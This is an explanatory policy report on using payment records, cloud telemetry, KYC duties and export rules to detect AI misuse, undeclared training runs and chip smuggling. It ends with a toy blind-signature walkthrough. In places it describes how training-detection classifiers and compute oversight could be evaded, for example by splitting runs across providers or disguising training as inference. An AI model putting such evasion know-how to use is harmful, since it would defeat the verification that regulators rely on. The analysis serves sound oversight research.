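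Suppose a customer asks a model for help with an attack and receives a 10,000-token reply. The reply costs 25 cents on a model that charges $25 per million tokens, and 40 cents on Fable 5.2, which charges $40 per million. The customer's bank sees a $5 purchase of credit, just as it would if the customer had wanted help with a job application.

The training run stands out because few companies spend $190 million on chips in three months. But an investigator who had only the total couldn't tell whether the developer had crossed the threshold. At AWS's price of $5.19 an hour, $190 million buys about 37 million H100-hours, enough for 5.3 × 10^25 operations. At the $2.35 rate for one-year contracts, it buys about 81 million, enough for 1.2 × 10^26.

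The range is wider still if the bill doesn't name the chip. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the newer B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November, and a B200 does more work in an hour than an H100. The developer may also not have trained anything, since a company with a popular chatbot could spend the same amount answering its users' requests.

### A million customers and a hundred misusers

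A developer could still look for suspicious patterns in small payments, such as prepaid cards or a billing address that doesn't match the customer's location. But misuse is rare, so most of the customers flagged could be innocent. If 100 of a developer's million customers misuse its model, a payment test that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 90 misusers and 9,999 other customers.

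| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 misusers | 90 | 10 |
| 999,900 other customers | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Fewer than 1% of the flagged customers have misused the model. Spending ten minutes on each of the 10,089 alarms would take the developer's staff about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. Closing the accounts without checking would cut off almost 10,000 innocent customers. For even half of the alarms to be correct, the test would have to flag no more than one innocent customer in about 11,000.

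A 90% catch rate is also optimistic for a test based on payments. Students and travellers use prepaid cards too, and a misuser who pays with their own card looks like any other customer. If the test couldn't distinguish misusers from other customers at all, flagging 1% of customers would catch about one of the hundred misusers.

The same test works much better for large training runs because there are few candidates. Suppose 200 companies rent enough chips for a run of reportable size, and two of them hide such a run. A test with the same error rates would produce about two correct alarms and two false ones, and an agency could investigate all four.

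### What the developer's logs add

Usage records help most when misuse is cheap, because the payment looks like any other purchase on a card statement. In Anthropic's distillation case, for example, the pattern of requests exposed the campaigns.

Suppose the developer now runs a second test, with the same error rates, on the requests of the 10,089 customers it has flagged. This test would again flag 81 of the 90 misusers and about 100 of the 9,999 other customers. Almost half of the remaining alarms would be correct, and a small team could read the conversations behind all of them.

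This calculation assumes that errors in the two tests are unrelated. In practice, some innocent customers will fail both. A freelance security tester hired to defend a client against a piece of malware might pay with a virtual card and ask how the malware works. The request log shows what the tester asked, but the developer may need to contact them to find out why.

If the payment test adds little, the developer could skip it and examine everyone's requests. The payment record would then be useful later, for identifying misusers and checking whether they have other accounts.

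### Telling training from ordinary use

A company that rents out chips has no log of requests, because its customers run their own software, but it does measure how they use the machines. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers, large and small, and read providers' privacy policies to find out which records they keep.

| Record | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
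|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, card, IP address | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing data | Number and type of chips, hours | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Data on the whole cluster of machines | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at the cost of slower work |
| Data on each machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | Partly, probably at the cost of slower work |
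| The work itself | Code, training data | No | |

The records that are hardest to fake therefore describe the amount of computing, while the customer's name is among the easiest to fake.

Providers can estimate the amount of computation from billing data alone by multiplying the number of chips by the time the customer had them and by the chips' usual speed. For example, 10,000 H100s running for 90 days at 4 × 10^14 operations a second each could perform about 3.1 × 10^25 operations, less than a third of the old US threshold. Even at twice that speed, the customer would have stayed below it. Such an estimate can show that a customer did not do a reportable run on that cluster, but it cannot show that a customer with more chips did one, since those chips may have stood idle or done something else. Counters inside the chips, traffic between machines and power use allow a closer estimate.

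To find out what kind of work the chips did, providers can look for features that Heim and colleagues expected of the largest training runs in 2024. These runs keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant level, with regular patterns of data exchange between machines and little internet traffic. A chatbot service constantly exchanges data with its users, and its workload rises and falls with demand.

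Classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, had already recognised AI work with 95% accuracy on one public dataset. Heim and colleagues doubted that this accuracy would carry over to a commercial data centre, because researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, on a few kinds of equipment. A 5% error rate might also be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

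They therefore proposed a sequence of checks. The provider first picks out the few customers with enough chips for a very large run, verifies who they are and asks what they intend to do. It then compares the machines' behaviour with each customer's answer, and follows up where the classifier is unsure. The first step does the most to reduce false alarms, because it removes nearly all innocent customers before anyone applies an imperfect test.

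Heim and colleagues left companies that sell access to finished models out of their proposal. Their method is designed to find large training runs, so a provider that followed it perfectly would learn nothing about a harmful answer that cost 40 cents.

### Tests since 2024

Rahman and Tajdari tested the idea on nine models of Nvidia chip. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that the chips already produce, including temperature, power draw and memory use. The readings contain no code or training data, but training still affects them because a model in training works backwards through its calculations after each answer to determine how to adjust its parameters. This takes about twice as much computing as producing the answer.

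Rahman and Tajdari's classifier correctly identified whether a chip was being used for training in 98.2% of 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work. It caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. They also tried many ways of disguising training, and accuracy on the hardest unfamiliar cases fell to between 43% and 87%.

More than 60% of those runs were training, a far higher share than a provider would see if most of its customers did other work. If only 100 of 10,000 jobs were training, the classifier would flag about 99 of them and 303 of the others, so three out of four alarms would be false. Because the classifier reports a probability, a provider could set a higher threshold for raising an alarm, but it would then miss more training.

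The tests also used machines with at most eight chips. The classifier recognised training spread over several chips at least 99.6% of the time, but a run with 32,000 chips might behave differently.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the electric current that a chip draws and analyses it in five-second stretches. It compares two kinds of detector. One, like Rahman and Tajdari's, learns from labelled examples of training. The other uses no examples of training and checks whether the current fits the work the customer declared. The second kind suits a customer who has promised only to answer requests, because the inspector doesn't need to foresee what else the customer might do.

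### Splitting the purchase

A customer can avoid one conspicuous bill by buying from several providers. If the developer in the first example divides its 69 million chip-hours equally among four providers, each receives about $48 million and performs a quarter of the reportable amount of computation. Heim and colleagues compare this to structuring, in which criminals break up a bank transaction to avoid an automatic report.

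Suppose the developer rents 32,000 chips from each provider in turn, for about three weeks. Each provider's total is below the threshold, but the rate of computing is still suspicious, because 32,000 chips running continuously would reach 10^26 operations in 90 days. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to estimate the rate of computing as well as the total.

If the developer uses all four providers at once, each supplies only 8,000 chips, so neither the total nor the rate at any one provider matches the full run. But the four groups of machines have to exchange data to train one model. Providers already meter the data that enters and leaves their clusters, so regular traffic with a rival's data centre would be a clue that the run is split. Someone would still have to combine the four sets of records to establish the total, which is easier if every provider reports in the same format.

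Adding up the records also helps only if each provider recognises training on its own machines, as Rahman and Tajdari point out. If the customer can disguise the training as ordinary chatbot traffic at all four, the combined total will look like heavy chatbot traffic.

Someone also has to know whose records to combine. If one company pays all four providers from the same account, its bank could tell a regulator which providers to ask. If four companies with the same owner pay through four banks, someone first has to discover that they are connected. Revealing such connections is one purpose of the identity checks that some governments have proposed for cloud customers.

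### Starting from a free model

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run the models. The user pays the developer nothing, and the developer receives no requests to examine.

The user may still pay for computing. Rahman and Tajdari ran large open-weight models, including DeepSeek's V3 and R1, on machines with no more than eight chips. Renting eight H100s at $2.74 per chip per hour costs about $22 an hour. Someone who rented them for four hours to plan an attack would pay about $88, and the provider would normally have no record of the questions or answers. A smaller model can run on a home computer without any payment.

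Open weights also reduce the cost of building a dangerous model, because another company has already paid for most of the training. A developer that adds a hundredth of the computing used in the first example pays about $1.9 million instead of $190 million, which is a large bill for a person but an ordinary one for a software company.

### Buying the chips

A developer can also own its chips. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reports an alleged purchase of 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. If each server held eight chips, a cluster of 32,000 chips would need about 4,000 servers and cost $1.1 billion at that price.

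A chip purchase of that size is harder to hide than a $190 million rental, but it reveals less about what the buyer does next. In three years, the same chips could complete twelve runs of 10^26 operations, or none. The buyer might pay a year before the first run begins. After the purchase, its main expenses are electricity, buildings and staff, and no outside provider meters its usage for billing.

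An inspector would have to measure the work some other way. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models the readings from a single electricity meter for a whole data centre. It compares a site where one large training run dominates with a site where the same share of the equipment answers requests. Both sites also run smaller training jobs in the background, as a real site might, so signs of some training wouldn't be enough to tell the sites apart. In the model, answering requests uses less power on average than training, even with the same share of peak power.

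The inspector could instead use the chips' own readings, but the owner controls the software that reports them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests building the measurement into the hardware, so inspectors can be more confident that a report came from the chips they meant to monitor. Rahman and Tajdari's method needs the same protection when the owner is the suspect.

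### Payments in a chip-smuggling case

Payment records have been more useful when buying the chips was itself the offence. US law restricts exports of advanced chips to China, so prosecutors need to show who bought the chips and where they went, but not what they computed.

Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Hsu and the company received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China.

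*Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a sworn statement by a special agent at the US Department of Commerce in the same investigation, describes an unnamed Houston company that bought restricted chips over the same months. The company, which seems to be Hao Global, paid a US technology company at least $60 million for chips. At least $1.5 million of its funds came directly from a Hong Kong logistics company, and it received other money from Chinese companies indirectly, for example through front companies.

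The direct payments were only about 2.5% of the $60 million. An investigator who searched for transfers from the Hong Kong company would have found a link to the customer but greatly underestimated the scheme's size. Even the $50 million transferred from China was less than a third of the chips' value.

Investigators relied on other evidence to show where the chips went. They used shipping records to trace some of them through Singapore and Malaysia to China. In May 2025 agents learned of pallets of chips in a New Jersey warehouse. Two days later, an undercover agent and others watched people replace Nvidia's labels with those of a company called Sandkyan, which Fox believes is fake. The export paperwork described the goods as "adapters". A cooperating witness worked for a company whose staff had inspected the chips for the Hong Kong buyer.

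The wire transfers support the case by showing who financed the purchases. By themselves, they would also be consistent with a lawful sale, since a Chinese company may pay an American one for goods that stay in the United States or need no licence.

In a newer case, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of the California firm EarthMade Computer, in October 2026. The US Department of Justice accuses him of smuggling servers to China (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). Kovar reports that, according to the indictment, EarthMade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies based in Malaysia between January and October 2024. A bank that looked only for payments from China would have missed these transfers. It might have questioned why shipping companies, which are normally paid to move goods, were sending so much to a computer seller. Lui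 is also charged with conspiracy to launder money, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

### Financial intelligence and a treaty on AI

Researchers have suggested using the same kind of evidence to enforce international agreements. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists financial intelligence among ten ways to detect forbidden training runs and data centres. Governments could require banks to flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, watch payments to known chip manufacturers, and compare the payments with customs data.

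Comparing payment records with customs records seems the most useful of these ideas. If a company pays for 4,000 servers and customs records show 400 arriving at its declared address, an inspector can ask where the other 3,600 are. The payment alone would show only that someone bought servers, as thousands of companies do.

Wasil and colleagues take suspicious activity reports as their precedent. They describe a report from the early 2010s that led investigators to an international bribery scheme and resulted in the seizure of more than $100 million. But banks know a lot about how bribes move, and a bribe is illegal whatever the recipient does with it. Buying chips is usually legal, so the bank would be reporting a purchase because of what the buyer might do later.

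They name shell companies as the main way to evade this method, and the Houston case shows how front companies can hide the source of some of the money. A government that breaks an agreement would have better options than a smuggler. It can order its own banks not to report and pay domestic manufacturers in its own currency, so that no foreign bank handles the money. Wasil and colleagues class financial intelligence as a method a country can use without the suspect's permission, but this holds only for transactions that pass through banks that country can question or spy on.

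Other proposals rely more on physical evidence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have the United States and China each use their own intelligence services to help check compliance, through satellite imagery, signals collection and other remote sensing. Signals collection could include intercepted financial messages, but satellites can find a large data centre regardless of who paid for it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections could often substitute for technical methods that don't exist yet.

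Financial intelligence would probably help most with undeclared training, one of the two violations that Wasil and colleagues had in mind. A training run at the scale of the first example needs a very large rental or purchase, and few organisations make either. Inspectors would still need usage records or a visit to find out whether the chips had trained a model. The method would work less well if the developer started from an open-weight model or already owned its chips when the agreement began.

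A payment could also expose some barred customers, particularly those who buy hardware. Hao Global's customers had to get tens of millions of dollars to an American seller, and American banks could see at least the last transfer. But when someone barred from using a model pays a reseller 100 yuan through Alipay, a foreign bank has nothing to flag.

When someone steals access to an AI service, the victim is billed for the use, so a bank that reported an unusually large bill would draw attention to the victim. If the thief resells the access, the income from those sales is a better lead, though it looks much like the income of any small online business.

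Banks can't detect harmful use by an ordinary customer from payments. They could flag a $5 payment to an AI developer only by flagging nearly everyone who buys credit, and the misuser's bank would have no reason to single out that report.

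## Could identity checks and reporting duties fill the gaps?

An investigator who traces bitcoin to an exchange can often get a name there because the law requires the exchange to ask for one. Governments could put similar duties on companies that rent out chips or sell access to models. The most likely rules to copy from finance are KYC checks, suspicious activity reports and the travel rule, which makes payment firms pass on details of the payer and the recipient.

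### The three duties and their equivalents for AI

When a company opens a bank account, the KYC check also covers its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, because a criminal could otherwise hide behind a front company. A suspicious activity report alerts the authorities to a customer they hadn't asked about.

Suppose Alice sends 5,000 USDC from her account at one exchange to Bo's account at another. The ledger shows only addresses, but the travel rule requires Alice's exchange to separately send Bo's exchange both customers' names and some account details. Police who start at either exchange can then find out who was at the other end. The American rule applies to transfers of $3,000 or more. FATF extended its version to cryptocurrency firms in 2019 and lets countries require less information for transfers under $1,000. The EU has applied the rule to crypto transfers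 of any size since December 2024.

The rule does little to identify buyers and sellers in AI purchases made through x402. If Alice first withdraws the money to her own wallet and then pays a seller who also uses a private wallet, no exchange is at either end of the purchase to collect or pass on their names.

Applied to AI, the duties might look like this:

| Duty | Seller of compute | Seller of model access | Reseller |
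|---|---|---|---|
| KYC check | Verify the company renting the chips and its owners | Verify the account holder | Verify its own customers |
| Suspicious activity report | Report a large training run that the customer can't explain | Report a customer who keeps asking for help with an attack | Report a customer who seems to be buying for someone barred |
| Travel rule | Find out from the reseller who is using the chips | Find out from the reseller which customer sent a request | Pass on the customer's details with the order |

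A duty on resellers would help identify the person behind a request, which checks on direct customers can't do. Suppose an authorised reseller with 300 customers on one account had to attach a customer number to every request. The developer could then block one customer without knowing their name or cutting off the other 299, and police would know which customer's details to demand from the reseller.

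The Chinese transfer stations already break Anthropic's terms, so they are unlikely to start labelling their customers with numbers. The duty could still make them easier to spot, because if honest resellers labelled their customers, an unlabelled account that carried many people's requests would look suspicious.

### Egan and Heim's scheme for compute

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes in some detail how the US government could apply KYC checks to rented chips. The scheme would cover companies with enough AI chips for a very large training run, mainly the big cloud companies. Egan and Heim leave open whether it should also cover firms that sell chips or train models on their own.

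The checks would start when a customer's total computing approached a threshold. Providers could estimate the total from their billing records. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4, which reportedly cost $50 million. Only a handful of models were that large in 2023. The threshold would need regular review, because better algorithms can produce an equally capable model with less computing.

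A provider might warn customers at 50% and 80% of the threshold and cut off any who reached it without passing the checks. Egan and Heim expect this to surprise few customers, because most use far less than the threshold and those who need more usually have to negotiate for thousands of chips in advance.

The checks resemble those for a company opening a bank account. The customer would supply proof of incorporation, lists of directors and board members, and each beneficial owner's date of birth, nationality, home address and official identity number. The provider would compare these details with government registries. It would also ask what the computing was for and whether anyone else would use it, then watch for broad changes in use, such as a customer who had planned to run a finished model appearing to train one instead.

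The provider would report customers who fit a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Possible warning signs include being on a US sanctions list, unclear funding, large data flows to a country of concern, and a request for much more computing power than the leading models need. None of these proves misuse, and some would also flag innocent companies, such as one with a senior manager who holds a post at a Chinese research institute.

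Egan and Heim prefer identity checks and reporting duties to banning all Chinese cloud customers. One reason is that a provider can cut off access to rented chips at any time, which isn't possible with chips that have been exported. They also worry that a ban would take business from American companies and push China to develop its own supply.

Egan and Heim recognise that customers could split a project among providers or hide behind shell companies. Providers could compare records to catch a split project, but US antitrust law may limit what they can share. Egan and Heim counted partly on a US register of beneficial owners, due to open in January 2024, to expose shell companies. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so the register is now little help in identifying the owners of American shell companies.

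Egan and Heim acknowledge that the scheme would also miss dangerous models that need little compute. It covers the development of models and leaves their later use to future work.

### The cloud rule of January 2024

The US Department of Commerce soon proposed a broader rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required every American seller of cloud infrastructure to run a customer identification programme, with no minimum amount of computing and no exemption for free trials. The proposal carried out two executive orders, one from January 2021 on foreign cyberattacks and one from October 2023 on AI.

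Providers would have collected each customer's name, address, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, along with the means and source of payment. They would have had to verify these details for foreign customers, including any foreigner who owned at least 25% of a customer or exercised substantial control over it, but not for Americans. A foreign attacker with an American address and a stolen card might therefore have passed as American. The Bureau asked the public whether the details would be enough to tell foreign customers from American ones.

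The proposal would also have required American providers to make their foreign resellers verify customers. Providers would have had to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The Bureau asked whether they should also report other "red flags", which would have been closer to a bank's duty, but it did not propose this.

The rule would probably not have covered ordinary API access. It defined cloud infrastructure as a service on which customers can run software they choose, and someone who sends questions to a finished model doesn't do that. It also left out American cloud companies' foreign subsidiaries.

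The Bureau estimated the cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The range is so wide partly because the Bureau didn't know how many companies resell cloud services. It expected each identification, including the paperwork, to take 20 minutes. At that rate, a provider with 100,000 foreign customers would need about 33,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for twenty people.

Some commenters on an earlier draft doubted the checks would work, because attackers know how to get around them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that good cybersecurity would do more against abuse than identity checks. The Bureau had partly accepted this by letting providers with an approved programme for deterring abuse apply for an exemption from the checks.

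The Bureau did not exempt small businesses, which make up most of the membership of i2Coalition, the industry group that submitted *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024). The Bureau reasoned that attackers could use even a small provider to reach the wider network. The worry is sensible, because attackers replace their rented servers quickly and would look for the seller that asked the fewest questions. But small firms have fewer customers over whom to spread the cost of writing a programme and paying a lawyer to review it every year.

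The department never completed the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still lists it as a proposal. When the government rescinded the 2023 order in January 2025, it removed the basis for the training reports and the duty on foreign resellers, which were the parts that mattered most for AI. The basic identity checks rest on the 2021 order.

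### Chips rented abroad

Export law had a similar gap. A Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an advanced American chip could often rent one in a third country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power through the cloud was not an export.

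In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to change the underlying law, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would let the Department of Commerce control a foreigner's access to restricted technology over a network if it decided that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The bill doesn't require anyone to check a customer's identity, although the department could write rules under it that did. PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill's referral to the Senate's banking committee as the latest step.

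Without waiting for the bill, the Bureau issued a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide a significant amount of computing to certain foreign companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. A data centre also needs a licence if it later takes on such customers. Both the supplier and the data centre therefore have to find out who the customers are and who owns them, directly or indirectly.

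Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s:

1. At $2.74 an hour each, 760 chips cost about $1.5 million a month.
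2. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, they perform about 2.4 × 10^24 operations in 90 days.
3. This is about a fortieth of the 10^26 operations at which developers once had to report a training run.

The rule therefore covers much smaller customers than Egan and Heim had in mind, but only those with the specified foreign ties. It adds up the computing power of data centres that are linked to work as one. If two unconnected centres each rented 700 H100s to the same Chinese company and had no other such customers, both would seem to stay below the threshold.

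*U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips. A company that profits from such customers has little reason to look closely at who owns them. The Bureau says "knowledge" in its export rules includes deliberately ignoring the facts, so a data centre can't protect itself by not asking. Existing suppliers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, so it is too early to say whether the rule works.

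Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, would add a form of suspicious activity report. Two members of Congress introduced it in June 2026, and under it cloud companies could report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Department of Commerce, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026). Reporting would be voluntary, whereas banks must report suspicious activity. A cloud company might therefore not report a large customer if it expected to lose that customer by doing so.

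### Duties in the EU and China

The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of using, or learning that they will use, more than 10^25 operations to train a general-purpose model, a tenth of the old American threshold. But the Act doesn't require the company that rented out the chips to send a matching report, so the Commission can't compare the two to find developers who failed to notify it.

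Since January 2023, China's rules on "deep synthesis", which covers AI-generated text, images, voices and video, have required services to verify users' real identities, for instance through a phone number or identity card number. Chinese phone numbers are already registered to named people, which makes such checks easy. The rules have not stopped Haotian, whose sellers appear to work from Cambodia.

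### What AI developers check themselves

Developers have introduced checks that the law doesn't require. In September 2025 Anthropic barred any company that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places where Anthropic doesn't sell its services, such as China. Until then, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could sign up as a Singaporean customer. The new rule still doesn't bar a Singaporean company that is 40% Chinese-owned.

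The rule gives Anthropic a clear reason to close an account once it knows who owns the customer, but it doesn't help Anthropic find out who the owner is. The Chinese laboratories in the distillation case used resellers and fraudulent accounts, so nobody gave the real owner's name. The largest campaigns that Anthropic has described took place after the rule came in.

In 2026 Anthropic also began asking a minority of Claude users for a government photo ID and a live selfie, which the identity-verification company Persona checks. Anthropic asks for them for certain features and when its safety systems trigger a request.

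OpenAI introduced a similar check in 2025 for organisations that want to use some of its most advanced models through the API. Someone at the organisation must show a government ID, and each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. This limit is an obstacle for resellers. A pool of 5,000 accounts, about the size of Alibaba's first pool of Claude accounts, would need 5,000 different IDs if every account had to pass within 90 days. At OnlyFake's price of $15 each, the forged images would cost $75,000, and they might still fail if the check included a live selfie.

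OpenAI has also used verification to give people more access. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, launched in 2026, lets customers who verify their identity use its models for security work that OpenAI might otherwise restrict. This should help legitimate security testers, whose requests can look much like an attacker's.

Checking people who ask for a sensitive capability makes more sense than checking big spenders, because a harmful answer may cost 40 cents. It also spares most customers the check. But a verified name doesn't reveal what someone intends, and a thief who uses a verified customer's API key gets that customer's access without being checked.

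### How well have the duties worked for banks?

Banks have decades of experience with these rules. Egan and Heim describe how American regulators left the reporting law of the 1970s unenforced until 1985, and many banks ignored it. After the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, reports rose sharply, but so did structuring, in which customers split cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. If an AI rule had a public threshold and no penalties, providers could ignore it and customers could split their payments to avoid being reported.

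Egan and Heim cite estimates that complying with rules against financial crime cost institutions $40.7 billion in the United States in 2022 and $274.1 billion worldwide. American institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 financial year. Dividing the American cost by that number gives almost $9,000 per report, but this overstates the cost of a report because the money also pays for identity checks and for screening customers against sanctions lists.

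Banks hear nothing back about most of the suspicious activity reports they file. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 of them. They had filed more than 640,000 reports in a year, and at the banks that kept track, a median of 4% led to an inquiry from law enforcement. The institute wants lighter rules, so it had reason to publicise a low figure. Investigators can also search the reports without contacting the bank, so the share they use must be higher.

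The criminal investigation branch of the IRS gives a much more favourable figure. A bank or similar firm had filed some kind of report on the main suspect in about 87% of the investigations the branch recommended for prosecution between 2022 and 2024. But these reports include the automatic ones for cash transactions above $10,000, and tax and money-laundering suspects often handle a lot of cash. Many suspects would have appeared in the files even if investigators had never found the reports useful.

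Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that authorities in the EU confiscated only about 1% of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014. That figure includes money found by any method, not just through bank reports. It doesn't count crimes prevented because a criminal couldn't open an account, which nobody has a good way to measure.

The number of attacks or undeclared training runs that authorities stopped because of a report would be a better test of a similar system for AI than the amount of money recovered, since a person who spent $5 on API credit leaves nothing worth confiscating.

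A regulator can fine a bank for missing a criminal but rarely punishes it for reporting an innocent customer, so a cautious bank files a report when in doubt. AI developers under a reporting duty would have the same incentive. Misuse seems to be rare, so nearly all of their reports could concern innocent people, and the agency that received them would need enough staff to find the few that mattered.

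### Who would be caught, and who would be shut out?

Identity checks would probably deter some people who misuse AI on impulse. Someone who has just uploaded a passport may hesitate to ask for help with an attack. Bans would also last longer, because a banned customer would need another person's identity to return, instead of another email address. If a crime took place, police could start with a verified name instead of whatever the customer had typed into a form.

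A determined criminal could use forged documents like OnlyFake's, or pass selfie checks with a tool like Haotian's. Some people will lend or sell their real identity for a small fee, which no test for forgeries can detect. Stricter checks would give suppliers in China's resale market another product to sell. This would raise the price of anonymous access, perhaps by enough to hurt resellers who rely on thousands of free trials, but it would barely affect a gang that needed only one account.

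Lawful users would bear much of the burden of identity checks. Some people have no passport or driving licence, or have one from a country the checking company doesn't accept. A journalist or dissident may have good reason not to link their name to their questions. Every company that stores copies of identity documents also becomes a target for thieves, who could use the stolen copies to pass other companies' checks.

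Identity checks look most worthwhile for large purchases of compute. If 200 companies rent enough chips for a reportable training run, checking each one at $50,000 would cost a regulator $10 million, less than a fifth of the cost of running 10,000 H100s for 90 days. These companies have registered offices and bank accounts, and they already negotiate contracts with the seller, so few would lose access for lack of documents.

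For ordinary API access, the same approach is hard to justify. At the Bureau's 20 minutes per customer, a developer with a million customers would need almost 200 people working for a year to check them all. Automated checks would be much cheaper, but forged documents and artificial faces are designed to beat them. If 100 of the million customers misuse the model, the other 999,900 would have handed over identity documents that no investigator will need.

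## Can payments be checked without exposing everyone's purchases?

A seller can confirm that a customer has paid without learning which requests the payment covered. The technique dates from the 1980s, and some AI services already use it. It protects honest customers, but it also removes the link between payer and use that investigators depend on. Several proposals therefore include a way to stop or identify people who break the rules.

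### What a public record would expose

Suppose a start-up pays for all its AI through x402 from one address, and a competitor learns the address by selling it something. The competitor could then read a history like this:

| Week | Payments on the ledger | What the competitor might infer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400 to a seller of model access | The start-up is experimenting |
| 5 | $6,000 to the same seller | It is testing a product |
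| 6 | $300 to a service that checks code for flaws | A release is close |
| 8 | $9,000 to a different seller, nothing to the first | It has changed supplier |

Some of these guesses may be wrong, but with card billing the competitor couldn't make them at all.

For a private person, the seller's name alone may reveal sensitive information. The ledger doesn't contain Alice's questions, but nightly payments to a chatbot for people with gambling problems reveal their subject. A payment to a seller of general-purpose models reveals much less. The record is also permanent, so someone who connects the address to Alice in 2030 can see what she bought in 2026.

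Crapis and Buterin, in *ZK API Usage Credits*, describe two poor options for API customers today. A customer can open an account with an email address and a card, which ties every request to a real person, or pay for each request on a ledger, which is slow, expensive and hard to keep private.

### The argument over monitoring

Civil-liberties critics object that broad financial monitoring collects records about everyone to find a few offenders. The payment test in the earlier example flagged 9,999 innocent people to find 90 misusers. People who think someone may see their purchases might also avoid lawful services they need. A government can find new uses for a database long after building it. The cryptographer Matthew Green warns in *Anonymous credentials an illustrated primer* (2026) that badly designed identity checks could create a "citizen-level transcript of everything you do online".

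Investigators can reply that payment records are less intrusive than people's conversations, and that police normally need a legal order to get a name. Investigators also can't always name a suspect in advance. The agents who caught Gratkowski started with an illegal website and needed Coinbase to tell them who had paid it, which Coinbase could not have done if the payments had been unlinkable.

This reply is convincing when the payment is itself good evidence, as it was in that case, but much less so for a $5 purchase of API credit, which does not show how the buyer used the model.

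### Blind signatures, step by step

A blind signature lets a seller sign a token without seeing it, like signing the outside of an envelope lined with carbon paper. RFC Editor's *RSA Blind Signatures* (2023) traces the method to David Chaum, who invented it for untraceable digital payments.

In a toy version, the seller publishes two numbers, n = 55 and e = 3, and keeps a third, d = 27, secret. All results are remainders after division by 55. The numbers are chosen so that raising to the power 27 undoes cubing.

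1. The buyer chooses the message 7, which will be the token's serial number, and a blinding factor of 3. She keeps both secret for now.
2. She cubes the blinding factor to get 27 and multiplies it by 7. The result, 189, leaves a remainder of 24. She sends 24 to the seller with her payment.
3. The seller raises 24 to the power 27, which leaves 29, and returns that.
4. The buyer divides by 3 to remove the blinding factor. In this arithmetic, that means multiplying by 37, because 3 × 37 = 111, which leaves 1. Her 29 becomes 1,073, which leaves 28. This is the seller's signature on 7.
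5. Later she presents 7 and 28. The seller cubes 28 to get 21,952, which leaves 7, so the signature is valid. The seller also checks that nobody has already spent a token numbered 7.

At the sale, the seller received the blinded message 24 and returned the signature 29. When the buyer spent the token, the seller saw message 7 and signature 28. A buyer with message 2 and blinding factor 23 would also have sent 24 and received 29, but would later have presented message 2 and signature 18. The seller's record of the sale fits both tokens equally well, so it can't show which one the buyer received.

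Real keys are much larger, because anyone can split 55 into 5 × 11 and work out the secret number. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) reports tests with a 2,048-bit key, which is more than 600 digits long. Real systems also scramble the serial number with a hash before signing it. Otherwise a cheat could choose a signature first, say 4, cube it to get 64, and divide by 55 to get a remainder of 9. The cheat could then present serial number 9 with signature 4 as a token without having paid.

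Suppose Alice uses her card to buy $500 of credit as 500 one-dollar tokens. Her bank and the developer both know that she spent $500, and the developer can check every token it receives. But it can't tell from the tokens which requests are hers.

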